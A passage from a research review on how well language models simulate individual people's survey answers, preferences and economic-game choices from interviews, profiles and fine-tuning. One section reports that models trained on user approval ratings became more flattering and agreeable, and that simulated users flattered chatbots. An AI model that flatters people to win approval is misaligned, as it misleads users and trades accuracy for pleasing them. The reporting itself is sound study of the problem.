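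When the researchers deleted a random 80% of the interview's questions and responses, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the full transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it only to 68.7%, so the person's way of speaking seems to add little beyond the content. Cutting 80% of the interview would probably remove Denise's story about the eviction. The model would do about as well without it on most of the 150 questions, but it might do worse on rent caps. An average over 150 broad questions mostly reflects the value of general information about a person, so it can hide how much a single detail helps with a particular question.

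### Five hundred answers and nineteen new studies

Toubia and colleagues, who created Twin-2K-500, first tested simulated people on questions that participants had answered twice. Accuracy was about 72%, which is 88% of the participants' own retest accuracy. Ahn and colleagues found in their reconstruction that predicting the average answer for everyone is more accurate. Peng and colleagues also object that the test did not compare the full profiles with demographics alone, and that it relied on well-known experiments that may have been in the model's training data.

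The team therefore gave the same participants new studies. Twenty-three researchers from different areas of social science designed 19 studies with 164 outcomes, and 1,784 people took part. Subjects included attitudes to hiring algorithms, willingness to share misinformation, privacy and luxury goods. The team registered the outcomes and basic performance measures in advance, but did not predict how well the simulated people would do.

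The model's accuracy was 0.748 with the full profile and 0.746 with the fourteen demographic facts, a difference small enough to be chance. The correlation across people was higher with the full profile, at 0.197 compared with 0.145 for demographics. The full profile's correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. The 500 answers therefore contained information about these people that their demographics did not, and the model used some of it.

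A correlation of 0.197 is still low. If the answers and predictions follow a normal distribution, a model with that correlation ranks two randomly chosen people correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The averages were not especially good either. On a typical outcome, the average simulated answer was about a third of a standard deviation from the average human answer. Peng and colleagues note that a researcher would get roughly the same precision by asking ten people.

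### How much the models miss

A correlation can be low even when people answer consistently. In Twin-2K-500, 61.2% of the variation around the averages is stable, but GPT-4.1-mini with the full profile explained only 5.28%. Ahn and colleagues found that the model recovered about a third of people's general tendency to give high or low answers, but only about a tenth of the much larger signal in how each person answers particular items.

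The models are good at predicting which questions attract high answers. In the 19 studies, GPT-4.1's average prediction for each question correlated at 0.774 with the average human answer. This is why Ahn and colleagues call such simulations "item-mean surrogates". Of the four datasets in which the real averages were more accurate than the model, three used prompting alone and one used a fine-tuned model.

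This result does not apply to every kind of profile. None of the four datasets contained interviews, and Opus 5.5 beat the most common answer by a wide margin when given interviews and survey answers. The useful comparison is therefore between the conditions in which a profile beats the average and those in which it doesn't.

### Whether the measure explains the difference

The two accuracy figures measure different things. Park and colleagues' 72.8% counts exact matches, and random guessing matches 35% of answers. Peng and colleagues' 0.748 includes credit for near misses, and random guessing scores 0.629 on that measure.

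Peng and colleagues point out that the 2024 interview study reported much higher correlations than theirs because it computed them across questions for each participant. That criticism applies to the earlier headline figures and still applies to the personality patterns in the table above. But the appendix to the current version also reports correlations across people for each survey question. For the interview and survey answers together, these average 0.64 on questions with ordered answers and 0.76 on yes/no questions. Participants' own retest correlations are 0.76 and 0.88.

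These are latent correlations, which run higher than ordinary ones. The method assumes that each person has a position on a continuous scale of opinion, that the answer options cut this scale into sections, and that the two sets of positions follow a joint normal distribution. It then estimates the correlation between the positions themselves. For a yes/no question on which both the people and the predictions split evenly, the ordinary correlation $\phi$ follows from the latent correlation $\rho$:

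$$\phi = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho)$$

A latent correlation of 0.76 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.55, and usually less when the splits are uneven. Since 0.55 is still far above 0.197, the choice of measure explains only part of the gap between the two studies.

### How closely the profile bears on the question

The cleanest evidence comes from Twin-2K-500, where Ahn and colleagues compared questions using the same people, profiles and model. On ten questions about support for particular policies, the model recovered 13.4 of 55.7 percentage points of person-by-item signal, or about 24%. On the 29 questions outside the policy task, it recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points, or less than 1%. People had stable, individual answers to both sets of questions, but the model predicted them to a useful extent only for policies. One likely reason is that the profiles include party and political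 leaning.

Park and colleagues give ordinary correlations across people between simulated and actual answers to individual survey questions, from their original simulations with GPT-4o. The correlation was 0.67 for views on government spending to help Black Americans, and the interview script has several questions about race, racism and policing. It was 0.17 for spending on space exploration, which the script never mentions. Participants' own answers about space correlated at roughly 0.7 over two weeks, so indecision does not explain the low figure. But covering a related subject in the interview was not enough to ensure accurate predictions. The correlation was only 0.04 for whether a racist should be allowed to speak in public, perhaps because that question is as much about free speech as about race.

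*Synthetic Personalities* reports simulations of 500 respondents to a German household survey, using three open models and tested on 183 held-out questions. The best correlation across people was 0.590, from Qwen 3 with each person's full set of profile answers. By the same calculation as before, a correlation of that size puts two people in the right order about 70% of the time. Qwen 3 is a much weaker model than Opus 5.5, and the survey wasn't designed for simulation. But the profile and the held-out questions came from the same survey, which covers topics such as work, family and household equipment. The answer to a question about someone's job is fairly easy to predict if the profile has a dozen other answers about it.

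*Synthetic Personalities* also varied the size of the profile. It added survey questions in order, starting with those whose answers spread most widely over the options, because a question that everyone answers alike does not help distinguish one person from another. Predictions kept improving as questions were added, but most of the improvement came from the first three-quarters. With the fullest profiles, the models were more accurate when the prompt listed a person's past answers in their original form than when it summarised them in a narrative.

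The model had a similar advantage when Park and colleagues used survey answers as a profile. To predict whether someone thinks sex before marriage is wrong, it could use that person's view of sex between teenagers. Judged in the same way as the interviews, the other answers stated or implied the missing one in 55% of cases. This tests whether a model can fill a gap in a questionnaire. A company asking about a new subject has a task closer to that in the 19 studies, where the model had to predict answers about hiring algorithms from a personality test and a pricing exercise.

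Social media posts can be a poor basis even for predicting personality. In the study by Di Cursi and colleagues, models given a person's Facebook posts often answered near the middle of the scale for people whose real scores were very high or very low. In other cases they did well at one extreme and badly at the other. More posts did not reliably reduce the error. When the researchers replaced the posts with the person's actual trait scores, GPT-4's answers fitted the profile, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. It could therefore play an anxious or outgoing person when told to, but had trouble inferring these traits from the posts. The two-hour interviews were more informative about personality. They included or implied the answers to 53% of the personality items, partly because the interviewer asked directly about stress, depression and anxiety.

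### Information that the model has but does not use

A weak prediction can mean that the profile lacks the relevant facts, or that the model failed to use facts the profile contains. Ahn and colleagues estimated how much relevant information the profiles contain by fitting a ridge regression, which uses a weighted sum of a person's recorded answers to predict each deviation from the average. They fitted the weights on some participants and tested the predictions on others. The regression explained 9.00% of the variation around the averages in the 19 studies, compared with 4.44% for GPT-4.1. In Twin-2K-500 it explained 15.35%, compared with 5.28% for GPT-4.1-mini.

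The profiles therefore contain at least two or three times as much usable information as the models extracted. The comparison is unequal, because the regression was fitted to other people's answers to the same question and the language model was not. A company with a new question could not fit such a regression. Even the regression explained only a quarter of the stable variation in Twin-2K-500. Unless more elaborate methods can find much more in the same records, most of what makes people's answers distinctive is not in these profiles.

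The interview study shows a smaller shortfall of the same kind. Decision trees, a conventional prediction method, reached 72.6% accuracy from survey answers and demographics after training on about 840 other participants' answers to each question. Opus 5.5 reached 69.3% from the survey answers without any such training, about as well as the trees did when they had only 200 participants to learn from. (A language model that the researchers fine-tuned on other participants, with interviews as well as survey answers, reached 75.2%.)

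*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) tested whether a model would predict answers better if given less text. It used 40 questions from Twin-2K-500 about whether the participant would buy a product, such as a box of fruit juice pouches, at a given price. Given the full survey history, GPT-5.4-nano predicted 57.3% of the answers correctly in one wave of the survey and 55.8% in the next. Random guessing would get half right, and participants repeated their own answers 85.0% of the time.

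An automated search then looked for parts of the survey history that improved the predictions. Using 20 people's decisions about 20 of the products, it selected two themes, restraint in spending and a preference for uncommon brands, which drew on seven survey questions. With the answers to those seven and a written rule for when each theme matters, the same model reached 62.3% and 62.6% on 30 new people and 20 new products. The longer prompt had also included the seven answers, so the model must have been using them badly. The gain is modest and the sample small. The improvement is also not due to the shorter prompt alone, because the rule came from other people's purchases.

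If Denise's transcript doesn't reveal what she thinks of the council's powers over landlords, a better prompt won't supply her opinion, and someone has to ask her. If the model reads about the eviction and the tenant upstairs but gives more weight to her age and party, selecting the relevant passages for the prompt might help.

### Whether newer models do better

Peng and colleagues obtained their main results with GPT-4.1, which is much older than Opus 5.5, but the difference in models probably doesn't fully explain why interviews gave better results. Park and colleagues originally ran their simulations with GPT-4o, which is older still, and its accuracy rose from 56.2% with demographics to 68.3% with the interview and survey answers. That gain of 12.1 points is close to the 12.4 points for Opus 5.5, which was about four points more accurate than GPT-4o with either profile.

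Part of that improvement may come from more consistent answers. When the researchers ran the same interview simulation twice, GPT-4o gave the same answer both times on 79% of questions and Opus 5.5 on 96%. After the researchers statistically corrected for this inconsistency, the two models' correlations with participants' survey answers were indistinguishable.

Personality is an exception. GPT-4o's predictions of the five traits from the interview had an average error of 0.67, slightly worse than giving everyone the average score. Opus 5.5 reduced the error to 0.57, clearly better than that baseline. Di Cursi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and open models of a similar age, so a current model might predict more accurately from the Facebook posts than theirs did.

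In the 19 studies, newer models did not predict answers better. Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 explained 4.44% of the variation around the averages, while GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro explained between 2.19% and 3.44%. Telling the model to reason step by step did not raise the share above 4.44%. On the purchase questions, Deng and colleagues gave the full survey history to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, and neither reliably outperformed GPT-5.4-nano in both waves.

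GPT-3, the oldest model in the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues analysed, had the highest score. In simulations by Argyle and colleagues, it explained 10.77% of the variation in answers to four questions from a 2016 election survey. Each profile was only a few sentences long, but it covered politics. The datasets differ too much to rank the models strictly, but a short profile on the right subject can evidently predict answers better than a long one on the wrong subject.

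None of these comparisons tested a model as recent as Opus 5.5 on the 19 studies. Peng and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could run that test, though they would have to check that the model had not seen the answers in training.

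## What fine-tuning adds and what it loses

A team could fine-tune a model to simulate Denise in three ways. They could train it on a thousand other people's survey answers, with each person's profile in the input. They could fit a small set of parameters to a few dozen of Denise's own answers, or they could train the model on her emails and text messages. The model would learn different things from each, and success with one is weak evidence that the others would work.

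### Training on other people's answers

Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on the same interviews and survey answers they had put into prompts for Opus 5.5. They trained an adapter of 117 million parameters, 0.43% of the model's size, in one pass through the data. Each training example contained one participant's interview and survey answers with some answers removed, and the model learned to supply the missing ones. They trained on four-fifths of the participants, tested on the rest, and repeated this until every participant had been in a test group.

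Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the 150 survey questions from 69.0% to 75.2%. Opus 5.5 reached 72.8% when prompted with the same profiles and not fine-tuned, and participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers. The fine-tuned model therefore closed about a third of the gap between Opus 5.5 and the participants' own consistency.

Fine-tuning helped little without a detailed profile. Given only five demographic facts, the fine-tuned model reached 62.2% and a prompted Opus 5.5 reached 60.4%. Decision trees trained on the same facts reached 62.1%, so those facts probably don't allow a much higher score. The interviews didn't help the trees, which reached only 61.6% when given each transcript as a list of numbers.

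Some of the gain may have little to do with modeling individuals. A model trained on 840 other people's answers to a question can learn which options people tend to choose, and that alone produces more exact matches. The gain was largest, at 8.2 points, on questions with ordered answers, such as whether the government spends too little, too much or about the right amount, compared with 3.6 points on two-option questions.

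Results on the other tasks were mixed. For personality, the correlation across each person's five traits rose from 0.71 to 0.84, about the same as for a prompted Opus 5.5. In the economic games, the average error was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for Opus 5.5. But the fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer, so its lower error reflects almost no ability to tell generous people apart from others. In the trust game, it sent 90% of the money, while participants sent 68% on average.

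Park and colleagues also compared the simulated sample with the real one on eight statistics, including the spread of answers and how closely opinions line up with ideology. On the median statistic, prompting with interviews and surveys removed 53.5% of the distortion found in simulations based on demographics. Fine-tuning on interviews and surveys removed 69%, and fine-tuning on demographics removed 28%.

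One of those statistics was the size of effects in five published experiments. The prompted model's effects were a median of 4.9 times the real size, and the fine-tuned model's were a median of 1.0 times. But the fine-tuned model produced an effect twice the real size in one experiment and no effect in another. It had also trained on other participants' responses to the same five experiments, so the result doesn't show that it could predict the effect in a new experiment.

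### New people and new questions

Ahn and colleagues compared two other fine-tuned models with their untuned versions and found that both had become worse at telling people apart. Peng and colleagues had trained GPT-4.1 on participants' answers to the Twin-2K-500 survey and tested it on the 19 new studies. Its recovery of person-by-item signal fell from 4.31 percentage points to 1.71, out of an estimated 47.8. Toubia and colleagues had lightly trained GPT-4.1-mini on the records of 500 participants, and its recovery fell from 5.67 points to 0.52, out of an estimated 54.8.

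Training raised the spread of GPT-4.1's answers to a typical question from 63% to 93% of the spread of real answers. But a perfect predictor of people's stable views would have a spread of only about 78%, so some of the added variation must be unrelated to what the real people think. The averages also became less accurate, which a researcher who checked only the spread would have missed. The mean gap between simulated and real averages grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

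The conflict with Park and colleagues' result may come from a difference between the tests. Their model was tested on new people but familiar questions, while the trained GPT-4.1 was tested on people from the same panel but with unfamiliar questions.

A much larger dataset, SocSci210, allows a more direct test of this explanation. It contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 social science experiments. Its creators trained Qwen2.5-14B on 170 of the experiments and kept 40 for testing. As Deng and colleagues point out, the main evaluation combined the predictions into distributions of answers. Ahn and colleagues instead scored the model on individuals, using de-meaned R²:

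| Model | Experiments used in training | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to reproduce participants' answers | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Trained by preference optimisation (explained below) | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| Untuned GPT-4o-mini | 1.50% | 1.77% |

On familiar experiments, both trained models distinguished people much better than the untuned model did. On new experiments, that advantage disappeared, even after training on 170 others. The 7.57% figure may make the model look better than it is, because the model may have trained on some of the answers it was tested on. Park and colleagues' test doesn't have that problem. The untuned model is also from a different family, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

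Unfamiliar questions probably explain much of the conflict, but they don't easily explain the result for the model that Toubia and colleagues trained. It was trained on 500 participants and tested on 1,557, which together make up almost the whole panel of 2,058, so the test was apparently on new people. If the training data included answers to the test questions, as seems likely, the model had much the same opportunity to learn as Park and colleagues' model, yet it got worse with training. Lighter training, fewer participants or the lack of interviews might explain this.

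Fine-tuning on other people's answers is therefore most promising for filling gaps in a survey that many people have completed. If nobody has answered the question about rent caps, these results give no evidence that training on other questions would help a model tell Denise apart from her neighbours.

### Parameters that belong to one person

Li and colleagues tested their small personal corrections on four Pew surveys and the General Social Survey, with 20 to 40 answers per respondent. Fitting one person's parameters took a minute or two on a single processor. The table shows accuracy on held-out questions. Its trained models are all versions of Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023.

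| Method | Gender and leadership | Trust in science | Family | Economic inequality | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard adapter for everyone | 65.5% | 70.7% | 56.8% | 47.1% | 43.4% |
| One adaptive adapter for everyone (AdaLoRA) | 64.3% | 70.7% | 60.1% | 47.1% | 56.5% |
| A private adapter for each person | 67.3% | 78.5% | 63.7% | 49.3% | 43.2% |
| Shared directions with a small personal correction | 68.8% | 78.6% | 65.4% | 49.9% | 46.1% |
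| GPT-5 prompted with a profile | 53.9% | 61.7% | 49.5% | 45.7% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 prompted with five relevant past answers | 63.8% | 70.0% | 61.7% | 52.1% | 51.1% |

The small personal correction beat the standard shared adapter in all five surveys, by 2.7 to 8.6 points. It also did at least slightly better than a full private adapter every time, as one would expect if a private adapter has more parameters than 40 answers can determine.

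The General Social Survey results are a reason for caution about these gains. AdaLoRA, which distributes its capacity unevenly across the model and has no personal parameters, beat the best personal method there by ten points, so a technical choice unrelated to personalisation made more difference than personalisation did. The result may be specific to one combination of method and base model, since AdaLoRA reached only 39.1% with a different base model, Llama-2-7B.

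GPT-5 also received only five of each person's past answers in the prompt, though all 20 to 40 would have fitted easily. The comparison therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning a model on someone's answers works better than putting them all in the prompt.

Sui and colleagues estimate more clearly how much the personal part contributes. In one task, Llama-2-7B predicted which tag a user would give a film. Its accuracy was 47.0% without personal information, 55.2% with the user's relevant history in the prompt and 61.9% with a private adapter. Their own system reached 64.5%. It selects from 32 shared components based on the user's history and the current film, then applies a correction defined by eight numbers specific to that user.

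The system reached 63.4% accuracy without the personal correction, so the correction added only about one point. Accuracy fell to 49.7% when the system selected components from a random subset instead of using the user's history. The history evidently matters a great deal, mostly because it helped the system choose among things it had learned from other people.

The shared components also let the system start with very little data. In sorting news articles into categories, the system reached 80.6% with a single item of history per user, while private adapters reached 79.3%. With full histories, putting relevant items in the prompt (81.7%) beat a private adapter (80.1%).

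Sui and colleagues checked that the histories contained individual information by computing the correction that each user's history implied. This correction was closer to what that user's new queries needed than a correction computed from another user with matching labels. But the usefulness of each shared direction varied greatly between queries from the same user. For film tags, these within-user differences accounted for 82.7% of the variation in usefulness. A fixed adjustment for each person can't capture this, because what is relevant about a person depends on the question.

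The same issues arise in research on annotators, who often disagree when labeling texts, for example when judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes training a separate adapter for each annotator on that person's labels and written explanations. It also describes training on pairs that contrast one annotator's response with another's. This contrast resembles subtracting the item mean before scoring a model, since both focus on what distinguishes a person from others.

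Models of individual annotators are limited by how much data each annotator provides. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) compares models for individual annotators with models for groups of annotators who tend to agree. The individual models were weaker for annotators who had labelled fewer texts. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) cites earlier work in which models with learned annotator embeddings did no better than a text-only model for annotators who were not in the training data.

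Researchers can also fit a model to one person without changing its weights. Zhu, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, used people's answers to a 120-item personality questionnaire to find directions in a model's activations that separate agreement from disagreement. They then shifted the activations along those directions whenever the model answered as that person. The method stores about 1,000 numbers per person. With it, the small Llama-3-8B matched people's answers to a 300-item questionnaire better than GPT-4o did.

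That test was easier than it looks. The 300-item questionnaire contains the 120-item one, so some test questions may have repeated the training questions. Zhu and colleagues also grouped about 307,000 respondents into 300 clusters and tested on the person closest to the centre of each. This sample is varied but leaves out people who don't resemble any large group.

### Training on a person's preferences

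Companies that run chatbots can collect ratings more easily than survey answers, because users only have to choose the better of two replies. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on such choices. For each prompt $x$, the data contain a reply $y_1$ that someone preferred and a reply $y_2$ that they rejected. Training compares the model, $\pi$, with a frozen copy from before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

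$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right], \qquad \text{loss}=-\log\sigma(m)$$

The margin $m$ grows as the model becomes more likely to produce the preferred reply and less likely to produce the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ converts the margin into an estimate of the probability that a person would choose $y_1$. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the original.

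Before training, the two copies are identical, so $m$ is 0, $\sigma(m)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the other, $m$ rises to 0.139, $\sigma(m)$ rises to 0.535 and the loss falls to 0.626. Training repeats such adjustments over many thousands of comparisons.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested a version of this method that gives each user ten "soft tokens". These are learned lists of numbers that the model processes as if they were words at the start of the prompt. Each user's tokens are a weighted mixture of components that all users share. If $m(u)$ is the margin when the model has user $u$'s tokens, and $m(u_0)$ is the margin with tokens for a generic user, the loss is:

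$$\text{loss}_u=-\alpha\log\sigma\big(m(u)\big)-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(m(u_0)\big)$$

Raising the weight $\alpha$ makes training focus more on individual users and less on the generic tokens, which the model uses for people it has no data on.

The data came from PRISM, a 2023 project in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies, giving about 46 ratings each on average. Two years later, 530 of them returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which. The models were an untuned Llama 3.1 8B, a version trained on everybody's pooled ratings, a version with personal tokens, and a Llama model prompted with the participant's demographics or with a written summary of their preferences. The participants' tastes had apparently not changed much, since 92% agreed that what they had written about their preferences in 2023 still applied.

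| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Rating compared with untuned model (0–100 scale) | Weekly price people would pay, compared with untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Untuned | 22.0% | – | – |
| Personal prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Most of the benefit came from training on human ratings rather than from personalizing the model. Personal tokens added 1.5 points to the average rating, and when participants ranked the models after full conversations, the difference between personal and pooled training was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already adapt somewhat to its users, because people with different tastes ask about different things.

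Prompting did worse than no personalisation, but this result may not apply to better models. The prompted models had 8 or 70 billion parameters. Their replies were also the shortest, and each extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, prompting no longer did significantly worse in people's choices and rankings. Personal fine-tuning kept part of its advantage, so longer replies do not fully explain its success.

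Fine-tuning also made the models more flattering. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the conversations on a scale from 1 to 10, and the fine-tuned models scored half a point higher for flattery and undue agreement and 0.63 points higher for behaving like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings for both. With length and the other graded traits held constant, each additional point of flattery was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. The increase for specific, concrete advice was more than twice as large, but training on approval will increase whatever people approve of, including flattery.

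A model that pleases someone is different from one that answers as that person would. The participants hardly ever flattered the chatbot, averaging 1.18 out of 10 for flattery. A model trained on their ratings learned to talk in a way they liked, which was not how they talked. Suppose Denise gives high ratings to replies that sympathise with small landlords. A model trained on her ratings might offer arguments against the rent cap that she enjoys reading, even if she is going to vote for the cap.

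DPO can train a model to please Denise, if the preferred replies are ones she liked, or to answer as she does, if the preferred replies are ones she gave and the rejected replies are other people's. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* uses contrasting pairs of the second kind. A finding that users prefer a personalised assistant therefore doesn't show that it could stand in for them.

### Simulated participants in the same experiment

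Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographics, values and stated preferences. In an easier version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In a harder version, it held the conversations itself before ranking the models.

Overall, estimates of each model's popularity from the simulated participants correlated at 0.98 or higher with those from the real participants. For individuals, the researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and averages 0 when one is random.

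| Ranking compared with the participant's own | Kendall's tau | Same favourite model |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's ratings in the same session | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o holding the conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |

The participants were not very consistent either. Their ratings and rankings disagreed on the favourite almost a third of the time, although they gave both within minutes of each other. But GPT-4o was much further from their rankings than their own ratings were.

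Part of the failure was due to position bias. When GPT-4o held the conversations, it ranked the first model in its input as the best 44.9% of the time and the last model 7.2% of the time. Real participants showed only a slight preference for the last position. The simulated participants also wrote long, polished messages, repeated details from their own profiles and flattered the chatbot much more than real people did. Some real participants started conversations about abortion or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but the simulated ones seldom did.

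These failures matter for research on personalisation because developers often test new methods on simulated users. The experiment used GPT-4o with fairly basic prompts, and better simulators now exist. One approach improves the description of the user and leaves the simulator unchanged. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had a model describe a user from a real conversation, had a simulator act on that description, and compared the result with the real conversation. They then used feedback from the comparison to revise the description. Fidelity, scored from 1 to 10, rose from 3.41 to 4.93 after one revision and to 6.10 after ten.

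Mehri and colleagues then trained a small model to write the improved descriptions directly, and these worked better than descriptions by GPT-5.5. In the main test, however, the description comes from the same conversation that the simulator must reproduce, so it can score well by summarising that conversation without predicting how the person would behave in others. They also report improvements on tasks outside that conversation, which are closer to what a simulated person has to do.

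### Training on one person's writings

In 2022, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser made the best-known attempt to train a model on one person's writings. As they report in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (2023), they fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett ten questions and collected four answers to each from the model. They discarded model answers that were too short and two that were unsuitable for other reasons, but did not select for quality. Readers then tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

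Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked the real answer 51% of the time, though the researchers had expected them to score at least 80%. Readers of a philosophy blog were right 48% of the time. People recruited online, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, were right 24% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues showed that a model could write new paragraphs that experts often took for the work of Dennett, a philosopher they knew well. The model was not simply copying him, and a search found 21 strings of six or more words that also appear in his works, mostly stock phrases such as "to fall into the trap of".

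This is weaker evidence about Dennett's opinions. The experts were choosing the most Dennett-like text from one real answer and four machine answers, so a single convincing machine answer could mislead them. On average, they rated the real answers 3.73 out of 5 for resemblance to Dennett and the model's answers 2.34. Some of the model's answers scored much lower, including one, rated 1.20, that called it very unlikely that chimpanzees can suffer and compared mistreating animals to mistreating a stone.

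Experts could also prefer a machine answer that disagreed with Dennett. Asked whether a robot could have beliefs, Dennett replied that today's smart machines don't have any, though he later wished he had added a sentence to his answer. Only five of the 25 experts chose his reply. Eleven chose a model answer that some robots already have beliefs and desires, perhaps because it resembles some of Dennett's early work. So the model's answer was plausible for someone with Dennett's published views, but it wasn't the answer he gave.

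Some of the correct guesses relied on cues unrelated to philosophy. The experts did best on questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, apparently because Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry" while the model generally used surnames. Readers never saw answers from an untuned GPT-3, so the experiment doesn't show how much the fine-tuning contributed.

More recent work often separates style from content. *Small Is Enough* (2026) presents a system that trains a personal adapter to turn machine-sounding text back into the user's original wording. The input already contains the content, so the adapter only has to learn the style. Such a system could make a statement sound like Denise whether or not she agrees with it.

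*YNTP-100* (Ding and Ito, 2025) tested both prompting and fine-tuning. One hundred people chatted with scripted characters for five days in English, Chinese or Japanese, and models used the first four days to predict each person's replies on the fifth. Including examples of the person's earlier replies in the prompt brought the predictions closer to the real replies in content. Fine-tuning did especially well at matching reply length and vocabulary variety in Japanese. The content measures compare wording and general meaning, so they can miss the most important difference between two replies. For example, they would rate "I'd vote for the rent cap" and "I'd vote against the rent cap" as very similar.

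### How much one person can supply

Dennett left far more material than almost anyone else could.

| Material from one person | Typical amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in one Pew survey | 20–40 answers | Li and colleagues |
| Ratings of chatbot replies | about 46 ratings | Kirk and colleagues |
| Personality questionnaire | 120 answers | Zhu and colleagues |
| Long survey in several parts | about 500 answers | Toubia and colleagues |
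| Two-hour interview | about 6,500 words | Park and colleagues |
| A philosopher's collected works | about 2 million words | Schwitzgebel and colleagues |

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues put the amount of data needed to align a model like Llama-2 at around three million sentences.

As with profiles in a prompt, the amount of training data matters less than its relevance to the question. Denise may have sent tens of thousands of text messages without ever mentioning rent control. A model trained on them might learn her jokes and her spelling, but her answers to ten direct questions about housing would probably reveal more about her vote.

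## Whether the model captures conduct and values as well as stated answers

A person's stated preferences are what they report wanting, believing or valuing. Their revealed preferences are what they choose when they have to give up something for it, such as money or time. Their values are whatever explains their choices across different settings.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, even when that means waiting longer for an appointment. By coincidence, all of these doctors practise family medicine. Suppose the patient, Denise, once said in a survey that a short wait matters most to her when choosing a doctor. Her choices show that she will give up speed for something else, but not whether that is family medicine or a good explanation. If she values having a say in her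 treatment, she will pick a heart specialist who explains things over a family doctor who doesn't, although she has never picked a specialist. A model with only her survey answer would recommend the quickest clinic, and a model with only her appointment history might recommend another family doctor.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a value. Ashkinaze and colleagues follow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. On this view, a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes they didn't does not value smoking. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) treats values as stable principles that guide a person across situations. These definitions can conflict when, for example, a fear of arguments explains much of what someone does at work and at home, but they wish to be rid of it.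 Values are also difficult to measure because researchers usually rely on questionnaires, which themselves record stated answers.

### Five games played for money

The interview study by Park and colleagues directly tests conduct, because the 1,052 people interviewed also made choices that could cost them money. They played five standard economic games with other participants. The researchers told them that one game, picked at random, would determine a bonus of up to $10.

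| Game | What the player decides | Choice that earns the player most |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | How much of $5 to give to another participant | Give nothing |
| Trust game, first player | How much of $3 to send to a second player, who receives three times that amount | Send everything |
| Trust game, second player | How much of the tripled money to send back | Return nothing |
| Public goods game | How much of $4 to put in a pot that the researchers double and divide among four players | Contribute nothing |
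| Prisoner's dilemma | Whether to cooperate ($6 each if both do) or defect ($8 against a cooperator, who gets $2; $4 each if both defect) | Defect |

Sending everything pays in the trust game because second players returned 47% of the tripled money on average, or about $1.41 for each dollar sent. In the public goods game, a player gets back only 50 cents for each dollar contributed.

Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's choices, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Its average error was 0.27 with only demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, a difference small enough to be chance. The two-hour interview and long survey had improved predictions of survey answers by 12 percentage points, but they did not improve predictions of these choices. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices two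 weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Interviews reduced the older GPT-4o's error from 0.30 to 0.28, which only matched the error from predicting the sample average.

People are also less consistent in these games than in surveys, but that doesn't explain the result. Among 200 participants examined more closely, 53% of game choices were the same two weeks later, compared with 80% of survey answers. Within each game, though, participants' first and second choices correlated at 0.44 on average, so there are stable differences in generosity that a model could predict. Predictions from the interview correlated with real choices at only 0.11, and predictions from demographics at 0.04. Correcting for inconsistency in both the people and the model raised the interview figure to 0.19, compared with 0.61 for personality traits.

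### Whether the model is too rational

Park and colleagues attribute the failure to "hyper-rationality", Peng and colleagues' term for simulated people behaving more rationally than real ones. To measure it, Park and colleagues calculated how far the simulated average in each game deviated from the human average toward the choice that earns the most. They counted deviations in the other direction as zero and averaged the results across the five games. The score was 0.042 for simulations given demographics and 0.043 for those given interviews and survey answers, compared with 0.013 when participants played again.

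The simulated players leaned towards the earnings-maximising choice on this measure, but the averages for three of the games cast doubt on whether they were trying to earn more.

| Average choice | Participants | Model with an empty profile | Model with demographics | Model with interview and survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game: share of money sent | 68% | 50% | 54% | 52% |
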